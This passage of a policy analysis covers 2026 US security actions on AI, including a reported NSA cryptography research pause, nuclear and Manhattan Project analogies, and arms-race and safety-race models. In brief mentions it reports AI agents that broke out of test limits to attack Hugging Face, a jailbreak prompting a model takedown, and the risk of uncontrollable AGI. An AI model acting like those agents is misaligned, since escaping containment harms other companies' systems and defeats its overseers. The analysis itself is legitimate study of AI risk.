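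Soghoian, an independent security expert, replies that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies will do the research Americans cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI made the point more mildly, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Defenders also need to know how bad a weakness is before they can decide which systems to replace first. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That is a low estimate, since CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, but most organisations will need much longer than eight months to replace their encryption.

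A brief pause could still be worthwhile if the companies used it to improve their security and the government used it to prepare its warning. A long pause would make sense only if Chinese researchers depended on American results, and the NSA has published no evidence that they do. The clearance rules would cause lasting harm whether or not they kept any secrets. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Major companies and independent experts insist that research controls would damage national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

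Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. Because the agency also breaks foreign codes, a "first look" would let it learn of an exploitable weakness before the people who depend on the code do. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or use it secretly, but Soghoian believes the procedure favours secrecy. The December warning is some evidence against the most cynical reading, because by urging everyone to replace the weak methods, the NSA also shortened the time it could exploit them itself.

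#### What the NSA has confirmed

The NSA has publicly confirmed that AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and that it wants a much faster switch to post-quantum methods. It did not respond to Reuters' questions about a pause. On 8 December it objected to the coverage, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Its denial does not rule out a pause in cryptography research, because the NSA could leave AI development in general alone and still ask three companies to stop one kind of research. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked firms to pause or narrow their cryptography work.

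The NSA probably did make the request, since several independent reports describe it and the companies' own statement shows that they consulted closely with the government on "what to disclose and when". Two anonymous people described the "first look" and the clearances as proposals that may change. VandeHei is the only source for the wider claim that the NSA holds back unreleased models.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

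On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice. This is plausible, but according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force was also due to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which suggests that it was not concerned only with secrets.

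Its name is weak evidence of how officials rate the danger, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for today's advanced models. None of these is superintelligent in the sense that Hendrycks and colleagues use. In the joint warning of 2 December, officials credited SI with the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and called American leadership in such technologies essential to security. They said the danger lay in its use "by cybercriminals and our adversaries". Clayton's statement three days later also combined American leadership with safety, and reminded the companies of commitments they had made in a "White House Accord".

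### Asset, threat or both

The table applies the securitisation checklist to these actions. "Accepted" refers to whoever had to agree for the action to take effect.

| Action in 2026 | Who spoke, and what was under threat | Who accepted | What was exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, February–March | Hegseth: military systems, from an unreliable supplier | Courts divided | Using a label meant for foreign infiltration against an American company |
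| Voluntary review order, 2 June | Trump: national security, from the most capable models | Developers that opt in | Little |
| Mythos takedown, 12 June | Officials: computer networks, from people using a jailbreak | Anthropic, under protest | Forcing a commercial model offline |
| EU response to the Hugging Face break-in | European Commission: other companies' systems, from poorly contained agents | Existing law suffices | Nothing |
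| Bills in Congress | Individual members: the public, and for Sanders the nation | Congress has not | New powers, if any bill passes |
| Cryptography pause, autumn | NSA, reportedly: American secrets, from theft by China | Three companies, reportedly | Halting civilian research without a published order |
| Encryption warning, 2 December | NSA and others: sensitive information and digital infrastructure | Eight companies | A rare warning, but ordinary advice |

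None of these is a completed securitisation of AI, mainly because they fail the first test. No official with authority over the response told the public that advanced AI threatened the survival of the state or of humanity. The pause comes closest to passing the other tests. Officials reportedly changed their actions, gave the threat as their reason and won the agreement of the companies that had to stop work. Whether the pause passes the fifth test depends on what happens next, because a request that a company can refuse is not an emergency power, but compulsory clearances for mathematicians would come close to one.

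American agencies now treat AI as both an asset and a threat. The military used it to choose targets and fought for fewer restrictions on it. The government also held back a model that outsiders could misuse and, by most accounts, stopped research that China might steal. Agencies mostly treat a capability as an asset when they or approved companies control it, and as a threat when it seems likely to reach somebody else.

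Officials usually treat fear of China as a reason to let American companies move faster, but in the encryption episode they reportedly treated it as a reason to make those companies stop. That case was different because a lead in code-breaking would have been worth little if China could steal the results, and because Americans depended on the same codes. Officials may apply this reasoning to other dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, where a discovery is easy to copy and the defence takes years to build.

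AI acting on its own has had much less effect on policy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did, on a small scale, what people worried about loss of control had warned of, but the attack prompted no known American measure as strong as the cryptography pause. Security agencies have long experience with theft and code-breaking, and they could ask three companies for something specific. When a model ignores the limits of its test, it is harder to know what to ask for beyond better containment, which OpenAI already had good reason to want.

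China's security agencies disclose much less. The state security minister's September article also presented AI mainly as a danger in hostile hands. China does openly require some safety review. Before release, developers must register many public AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment that gives heavy weight to political content. No reports describe a Chinese agency asking a domestic company to stop a line of AI research. This is weak evidence that none has, because the American request stayed secret for weeks until it leaked.

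## Historical analogy: what the nuclear comparison can show

American officials often compare AI with the atomic bomb when they explain why it is a security matter. They are arguing that because the two cases share some features, something true of the bomb will also be true of AI. The argument works only if the shared features are the ones that made it true of the bomb. Whales and sharks have a similar shape, and someone who had studied only sharks could correctly infer that whales swim well, because swimming well depends on shape. They would be wrong to infer that whales can breathe underwater, because that depends on gills, which whales lack.

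Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium. Controls on bomb-grade uranium and plutonium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because nobody can make a bomb without one or the other, and few states could produce them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that the comparison holds in this respect, because developers need advanced chips to train a leading model, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing supply. But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and a finished model, unlike a bomb, can spread as a copied file. The comparison therefore supports the claim that chip controls can slow the training of new models, but not the claim that they can stop existing ones from spreading.

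### How leaders use precedent

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) argues that historical precedents shape which policies leaders choose, as well as how they sell them. Sceptics think that leaders choose a policy for other reasons and then look for a precedent to justify it. Khong used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study the American decisions of 1965 to intervene in Vietnam, and found that officials relied on past cases to judge what kind of situation they faced and which options might succeed. The Korean War was especially influential. The Americans had stopped a communist state from conquering its southern neighbour, but China had entered the war when American troops approached its border. Officials concluded that they could save South Vietnam too, provided they escalated gradually.

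George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought Vietnam was more like the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 than like Korea. Ball pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion by a regular army, while South Vietnam had neither a stable government nor a clear front line. These differences mattered because both features had helped the Korean intervention work. Ball lost the argument. Khong uses research in psychology to explain why officials often handle analogies badly. They tend to pick a precedent for its surface resemblance and then discount evidence that doesn't fit.

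McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers find historical analogies tempting when they face a complex problem and cannot tell which direction to take. AI is such a problem, and nuclear weapons will come to mind whether or not the comparison fits, because they are the most vivid example of a dangerous new technology.

### Hatz's defence of the comparison

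Hatz is more favourable to the nuclear comparison. She gathered the 43 works she reviewed through a keyword search of academic databases and the web, then added works from their reference lists. Each had to focus mainly on the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that made no recommendations or did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Most of the remaining authors had therefore already found the comparison useful enough to study in detail, so the review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy but weaker evidence of whether it misleads anyone.

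Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first group covers the early development of a transformative technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their findings secret. The second deals with strategy between rival powers, and the third with international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The fourth, a newer group, draws lessons from nuclear power for domestic safety rules. These lessons are the easiest to transfer, because they don't depend on how rival states behave. A regulator can require an AI developer, like a reactor operator, to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed threshold.

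Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the cases differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary, examples of policies that failed, and precedents that make bold proposals respectable. Stafford and colleagues drew on that vocabulary when they combined the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another, with the economics of patent races. Their model suggests that safety research can increase danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The physicist Niels Bohr provides a precedent for bold proposals, having argued to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. Someone who now proposes an international monopoly on AI chips can point out that serious people have considered similar ideas before.

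Critics think the comparison does more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. Klyman and Piliero argue more specifically that AI has no equivalent of the uranium enrichment threshold that inspectors can monitor. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

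These objections are strong against anyone who wants to copy nuclear policy, but Hatz does not recommend that. She would count the lack of a line between peaceful and military AI as a useful lesson from the comparison. The disagreement is partly about who makes the comparison. Stafford and colleagues had to define the security dilemma to model it. Politicians who call AI an arms race don't define the term, so listeners interpret it using what they remember of the Cold War.

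Hatz also understates how similar two cases must be for one to serve as a warning about the other. Researchers can learn from the IAEA's methods that software would be much harder to inspect than uranium, a lesson that depends on the cases being different. But Ord warns that secrecy will fail for AI because it failed at Los Alamos, and this holds only if the causes of the wartime leaks are also present in AI development, such as a determined rival and ideas that a single employee can carry out of the building.

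How radical a proposal is does not show whether it is wise. Bohr's idea was radical in 1944, but so was spending about $2 billion in wartime on a weapon nobody had built before.

### A new Manhattan Project

The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or surpass people at every mental task. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give AI projects a "DX rating", the highest priority level, which requires American suppliers to fill those projects' orders before lower-priority ones.

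In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called AI "the next Manhattan Project" at Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the atomic bomb, and said that the wartime project had come together in two and a half years, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*. Later that week, at Oak Ridge, which had enriched uranium for the bomb, he called for a "Manhattan Project 2". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* records that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, accompanied him. In November President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

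#### Ownership

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were also contracts with industry, which is a fair reply to the objection that private involvement alone ruins the comparison. But DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plant, the plutonium and the bomb, whereas frontier AI companies own their models and sell access to the public. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that the main actors, investments and intellectual property in AI are private, and that companies are already spending enormous sums to win a market.

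The American government owned neither Mythos nor Fable 5, yet its intervention in June took both offline worldwide, as *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts. An article in the South China Morning Post therefore goes too far in concluding from the Genesis Mission that the state has gone from owner to "mere tenant". However, the power to switch off a product does not let officials decide what the company builds next, as General Leslie Groves could when he ran the Manhattan Project.

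#### Secrecy

Groves kept the Manhattan Project secret from the enemy and most of the people working on it. Germany could hardly respond to a programme it knew so little about. By contrast, the commission published its recommendation, and Wright announced "Manhattan Project 2" at a news conference. A public American commitment to reach AGI first would give China a reason to start a matching programme or speed up an existing one.

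A secret project would have other drawbacks. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the dissent of atomic scientists. In July 1945, for example, Szilard and dozens of colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published the surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. AI researchers can still make such objections in public, and many do, but they would probably lose some of that freedom in a classified national project.

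#### Purpose

The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939 feared a German bomb, although they had little evidence of how far Germany had got. Kuiken reasons about China in much the same way. He told Axios that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them about it. This is sensible advice for avoiding surprise, but it would justify a crash programme whatever China was doing. The German case is a reason for caution because the scientists' fear proved unfounded.

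When Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese. That preference makes sense for a bomb, which does not choose its own targets, but for AGI it assumes that whoever builds the system can control it.

In practice, the US government has started two policies that are much less like a weapons programme, and neither is a race to AGI. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Energy Department to combine supercomputers, federal data and AI models in one platform, and to list at least 20 scientific problems for it to work on, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. Energy Secretary Chris Wright's announcement at Oak Ridge was mainly about support for nuclear energy to power AI, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN.

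#### End point

On 16 July 1945 everyone watching the test in New Mexico could see that the bomb worked. Physicists had understood the main principles of fission before the project began, so most of the work was engineering towards a known goal. AGI has no equivalent test. The commission defines it as AI "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, and adds that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard without meeting the second. The Genesis Mission has no fixed end point either, since officials must update its list of problems every year.

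Reaching a clear end point would not necessarily end a race. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly four years after its first nuclear test. Klyman and Piliero point out that the advantages of AI do not level off. Once a country has enough warheads to destroy its enemy, more warheads add little, but a better AI model may be worth having no matter how good the last one was.

The Manhattan Project shows that a government that knows exactly what it wants can get it much sooner by spending heavily and giving its own orders priority over other customers'. This lesson might apply to building power stations, or data centres secure enough to keep out foreign spies. It gives little reason to expect the same success with AGI, because nobody has defined AGI precisely enough to specify it in a contract.

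Urgency itself affects policy, so the name matters even if, as supporters could argue, it is only meant to convey urgency. The Genesis order claims little more than that. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts that nuclear analogies are useful for some things, such as drawing attention to the power a few individuals hold over the release of AI models. But she thinks these analogies are steering AI policy in the wrong direction, and says analysts have examined the Manhattan Project framing too little. She wants to give the government time and space to address the threats from advanced AI. A project that aims to finish first would leave the government less time and space to do this.

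### Electricity, germs, the Moon and nuclear winter

Countries gained from electricity by wiring up their factories and homes, and it mattered little who had built the first generator. If AI is similar, how widely a country uses it will matter more than a lead of a few months in developing it. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, thinks that people draw such parallels by reflex, and that nuclear weapons are a better guide to AI's systemic risks and to the weakness of the institutions meant to manage them. Electricity is also a poor guide because AI, unlike a generator, may speed up its own development by helping to design better versions of itself.

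Biological weapons resemble AI in ways that nuclear weapons do not. Pathogens copy themselves, much laboratory work serves both medicine and warfare, and an outbreak can spread back to the country that started it. Klyman and Piliero suggest requiring AI companies to carry out risk assessments like those for dangerous biological research. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty banning biological weapons, which also shows how hard such technologies are to control.

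Barnhart, whose work Hatz reviews, uses the space race to show how prestige, a motive that security experts can easily miss, drives competition in technology. The United States did not need a man on the Moon to be safe from Soviet missiles. Some American and Chinese spending on AI may likewise be motivated by a desire to be seen as the leader. If so, security assurances would do little to reduce that spending.

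The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares AI with nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. It argues that harm from AI is more likely to spread through social and technical systems in uncertain ways than to happen all at once, and that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. Nuclear winter would also hurt the country that attacked, even if nobody fired back. The weaknesses that AI found in encryption were somewhat similar, because Americans relied on the same encryption as everyone else. But the article's examples, such as disinformation and political polarisation, are mostly gradual, so they offer little guidance on an AI system that does great damage in a few hours.

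### Checking the conditions

Each of these comparisons fits AI in some respects, so choosing the best one would settle little. It is more useful to take one result from the Cold War, identify the conditions it depended on, and check whether each holds for AI.

Klyman and Piliero hope that the United States and China will share AI safety technology, because the Americans shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The sharing worked because both governments wanted firm control over their own weapons, and because the Americans could explain the idea of a lock without revealing how to build a better warhead. Ding, in another study that Hatz reviews, found that more complex nuclear safety technology was harder to share because it required close technical cooperation and great trust.

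Both governments probably want firm control over their AI systems too. But safety and capability are often difficult to separate in AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. The precedent therefore gives some hope for sharing simple things, such as a procedure for isolating a model during tests, but much less for sharing advanced training methods.

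The main difficulty with this approach is that there was only one Cold War. Nobody can rerun it without the hotline, or with a different American president in October 1962, to find out which conditions were essential and how much was luck. A missing condition therefore weakens a conclusion but does not disprove it, because something else may serve the same purpose. For example, Soviet leaders long refused to let foreign inspectors into their missile bases, but by the early 1970s American satellites could count the silos.

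## Arms race: whether competition in AI development is one

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up of weapons by two states or alliances with conflicting aims or mutual fears. Colin Gray later added that each side must see the other as an enemy and design its forces with that enemy in mind. Barry Buzan and Eric Herring reserved the term for unusually intense competition, since most armies replace old equipment whatever their neighbours do. Together, these definitions require hostile rivals that build up their military capability in response to each other's acquisitions, and do so faster than routine replacement would explain.

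The naval race before the First World War had all of these. In 1908 Germany decided to start building four large warships a year. Britain had planned to order four in 1909 but ordered eight.

Other kinds of race lack at least one element of an arms race. Two phone makers compete for customers, but neither threatens the other's security. Scientists racing to make a discovery can stop once somebody has made it. The Moon race was largely about prestige, and it ended when the Americans landed. An arms race has no natural end, because each side wants to be strong relative to the other.

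Huntington thought that races to build better weapons were less likely to end in war than races to build more of them, because each new weapon gives the side that is behind a new chance to catch up. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own large fleet of older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's. AI competition is largely about quality, so his argument is mildly reassuring, unless one new system gives its owner a lead that nobody can close.

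### How much of AI competition fits

The American and Chinese armed forces are hostile rivals, since both are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. It is harder to say whether they are engaged in a military build-up. James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, says that "AI is not an arm" and calls the phrase "AI arms race" intellectually lazy. In his view, companies build AI mainly for profit, and revenue and market share best measure their success. Governments could count battleships and missiles, but AI has so many statistics that people can support any story by choosing among them.

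Lewis calls AI a software tool that is "not easily made lethal". That is true of most of what AI companies sell, but it is too broad, since the American military has already used AI to help choose targets in Iran. He also says that neither side has a chokepoint it can use to deny AI to the other. This holds for AI in general, but American chip controls have left China with far less computing power than it wants.

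Paul Scharre, one of the CNAS analysts who want the government to prepare for AI as a threat actor, argued in 2021 that even military AI was not an arms race, because it took up less than 1% of the American defence budget, far too little to count as an abnormal build-up. He worried more that armed forces would skimp on testing to be first to use new systems. His spending figure is now old, and targeting software, drones and hacking tools are the parts of AI that come closest to Huntington's definition of an arms race.

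The strongest reply to Lewis concerns general AI systems. If the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every other, as Aschenbrenner believes, then a commercial data centre would be a military asset even if no soldier used it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this possibility, a "decisive strategic advantage", part of their definition of racing, but they doubt that a small lead would be enough. An AI system that could overpower today's armies might not overpower a rival whose AI is a few months behind. A country might need a very long lead, and its rival could shorten that lead by stealing model weights or training on the outputs of the leader's models.

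The evidence that the American and Chinese governments respond to each other is mixed. The United States restricts chip sales to China because of what China might do with the chips, which looks like arms-race behaviour. But it has also allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), whereas no Cold War government sold its rival missile parts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) listed other signs that no race to AGI was under way: governments invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many developers published their model weights. Some of these signs are weaker now that the American government has tightened limits on Chinese access to computing power abroad and the NSA has reportedly proposed security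 clearances for some AI research.

The AI researcher Katja Grace objected to the comparison for a different reason in a 2023 article for *Time*. She argued that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to build uncontrollable AI might be the AI itself. Grace compared the competitors to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. They could all reach it by walking carefully, but one of them might start running for fear that somebody else will. Her objection concerns whether running is sensible, which depends on how likely the ice is to break, rather than how an arms race is defined.

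Competition in AI development is mostly commercial, but it includes a smaller military competition that may already be an arms race. The commercial part would become one too if both governments came to believe that a general lead in AI was decisive and built up their AI in response to each other.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations:

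dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are each side's level of arms, such as its yearly military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The fatigue terms m and n measure how much the burden of each side's own arms slows its buildup. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a side arm even if its rival had no weapons.

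If m and n are positive and mn is greater than ab, both sides settle at a steady level. If ab is greater than mn, reaction outweighs fatigue, and any race that starts keeps accelerating.

Suppose both sides start with no arms and both grievances are 10. In a stable case, a and b are 1 while m and n are 2, so mn is 4 and ab is 1. Each side has 6.3 units of arms after one year and 9.5 after three, and both level off at 10. At that level, reaction and grievance together add 20 units a year to each side, and fatigue removes 20. If the coefficients are swapped, so that a and b are 2 while m and n are 1, each side has 17 units after one year and 191 after three, and both keep growing without limit.

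Richardson found that his equations fitted the military budgets of the main European powers between 1909 and 1913, but that was only a few years of data. Researchers who tried the equations on American and Soviet budgets had much less success, partly because each country's spending also depended on its own politics and on what it had spent the year before.

For AI, x and y could stand for each country's computing capacity. Fatigue works differently here, because a battleship costs money every year and earns none, whereas a data centre can earn revenue that helps pay for the next one. Revenue lowers m and could make it negative. American capacity would then grow even if a were zero, meaning that American developers ignored China. Rapid growth in AI spending is therefore poor evidence of an arms race. Better evidence would be plans by American companies to build less if Chinese companies stopped.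 It seems doubtful that they have such plans while China has so much less computing capacity, and they probably watch each other more closely than they watch Chinese companies.

AI developers still face limits that act like fatigue, including investors' patience and shortages of electricity and chips. If revenue disappointed investors, m could rise quickly. American export controls raise n by making good chips scarce in China. Richardson left out the possibility that one side could increase the other's fatigue in this way.

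If x and y represent only spending on military AI, the equations mean roughly what Richardson intended. A targeting system brings its owner no revenue, and a general who sees a rival's drones is likely to ask for more. There could therefore be an arms race in military AI while the much larger civilian industry grows for other reasons.

### The security dilemma and the missile gap

Richardson's equations do not explain why a state reacts to its rival's arms. In the 1970s, the American political scientist Robert Jervis offered an explanation based on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when states could not tell whether their neighbours' preparations were defensive or offensive. A border fort is clearly defensive, for example, but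 a tank division could be meant for either defence or invasion.

AI does badly on the second of these tests. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them, and the size of a data centre doesn't show which the owner intends. Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will favour attackers or defenders. Even a statement meant to reassure one side's public may alarm the other side. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei sees this as protection against authoritarian states, but a Chinese general could easily read it as a threat.

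Jervis also described two models of conflict in which opposite policies fail. In the spiral model, both states want only to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Threats make things worse and reassurance helps. Historians often give Europe before 1914 as an example. In the deterrence model, one state is an aggressor and takes concessions as a sign of weakness, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s, so reassurance makes things worse. Governments usually have to choose a policy before they know which model fits.

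The "missile gap" shows how far a government can misjudge its rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these forecasts by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the American estimate down to between 10 and 25 missiles. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had several times as many.

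The Kennedy administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. In 1962 the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness in long-range ones, and after the crisis that followed it built up its long-range force. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped to produce an arms race.

Rendall and colleagues suspect that something similar is happening with AI. They find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had created nearly all of the story of such a race. Technology companies, which do much of the lobbying, know more about AI than officials do and gain from policies that treat China as close behind. The US Air Force was in a similar position in the 1950s,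 when it gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and wanted more missiles of its own.

This comparison is useful as a warning, but public statements are weak evidence of what a secretive government intends. Misjudgements about AI could also go in either direction. Americans might underestimate Chinese developers who rent chips abroad or train on the answers of American models. Satellites could settle an argument about missiles because analysts only had to count them. Satellite photographs of a Chinese data centre can help analysts estimate its electricity use, but they don't show what its models can do or what its owners plan.

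### Trading safety for speed

Most arms races are dangerous because somebody might use the weapons. A race to build powerful AI could do harm earlier, if developers cut back on safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. At 1, it considers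 a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the better one is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it took more care, its rival could overtake it by taking less. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and at 0.2 it can be completely safe, because its rival would rather lose to a careful winner than win recklessly. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

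Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's margin, which leaves it less room for caution. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 1/3 in a race of two and 1/6 in a race of five. The danger falls if skill varies more widely, since skill then matters more than taking risks.

In the model, information can increase the danger, most of all when it reveals a close race. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows its own or its rival's skill. If both teams know both skills, the winner's safety level averages only a third. Teams that know they are closely matched cut safety almost to nothing, and the extra care taken by a leader that knows it is far ahead does not make up for this. The missile gap resembles the case of the distant leader, because better information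 showed the Americans that they had less to fear.

The model differs greatly from real policy. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot stop or agree with the others to slow down. The model also assumes that safety always slows development, although a company with unreliable systems may lose time and customers. It leaves out the danger, identified by Stafford and colleagues, that safety research may hasten risky releases, much as better brakes can encourage people to drive faster.

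Newer work supports the idea that competition itself is a large part of the problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk over time, to as much as 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the experiment. The results, together with a model of the same game, suggest that people can make unsafe choices because of early momentum, the other player's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. However, unlike the risk in the experiment, an AI disaster would also hurt people who had no part in the race.

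Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies at the stage when AI has begun to automate AI research. This stage lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common speed rule. The desire to win explains most of the difference. Gan took the 18 months from an existing scenario and fitted the model to it, so the figures are illustrative rather than a forecast. The White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

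### Whether racing is the best choice

People who want the United States to race often argue that it has no choice. If China holds back, the United States can win by racing, and if China races, the United States must race to avoid losing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both held back than if they both raced.

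In a stag hunt, by contrast, each player's best choice is to do what the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but a hunter whose partner leaves to chase a hare will catch nothing and would do better to chase hares too. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, provided that each player trusts the other enough.

The table compares one player's payoff in each game. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to describe the case for racing, and the stag hunt numbers come from Katzke and Futerman. The last two rows show an invented winner-takes-all race. AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, but deploying it subtracts 10 from that player's payoff, and it has a 40% chance of escaping control and harming both players equally. If both race, each has an even chance of being first.

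| Game | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Winner takes all, disaster costs each side 100 | 0 | 10 | −40 | −15 |
| Winner takes all, disaster costs each side 200 | 0 | −30 | −80 | −55 |

The winner-takes-all race is a prisoner's dilemma when the loss from a disaster is 100, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When the loss is 200, the race becomes a stag hunt. Racing against a rival that holds back then brings a loss of 30, so a player that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same.

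Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a general version of this result. They compare the expected loss from a disaster with the value a country can expect to gain by racing alone, which depends on how much better it is to come first and how much racing improves the odds of doing so. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss is smaller than the expected gain, and a game like the stag hunt if it is larger.

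They also consider a longer race in which countries earn something from AI before anyone builds AGI. Cooperation is then easier to sustain if careful development pays better than racing in the meantime, especially when AGI is far off. But if customers reward whoever releases a new model first, revenue makes restraint harder.

#### The suicide region

Tan (2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. Tan compares deploying AGI first with coming second. If the AI escapes control, it ruins both players, so the loss appears in both payoffs and cancels out. The table shows the same effect. If the rival races, racing beats holding back by 25 points whether the loss from a disaster is 100 or 200.

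Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which a player expects to lose by deploying a system but deploys it anyway because it expects to lose more by coming second. The region gets larger as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that held its fire could expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gave it a stronger reason not to strike first.

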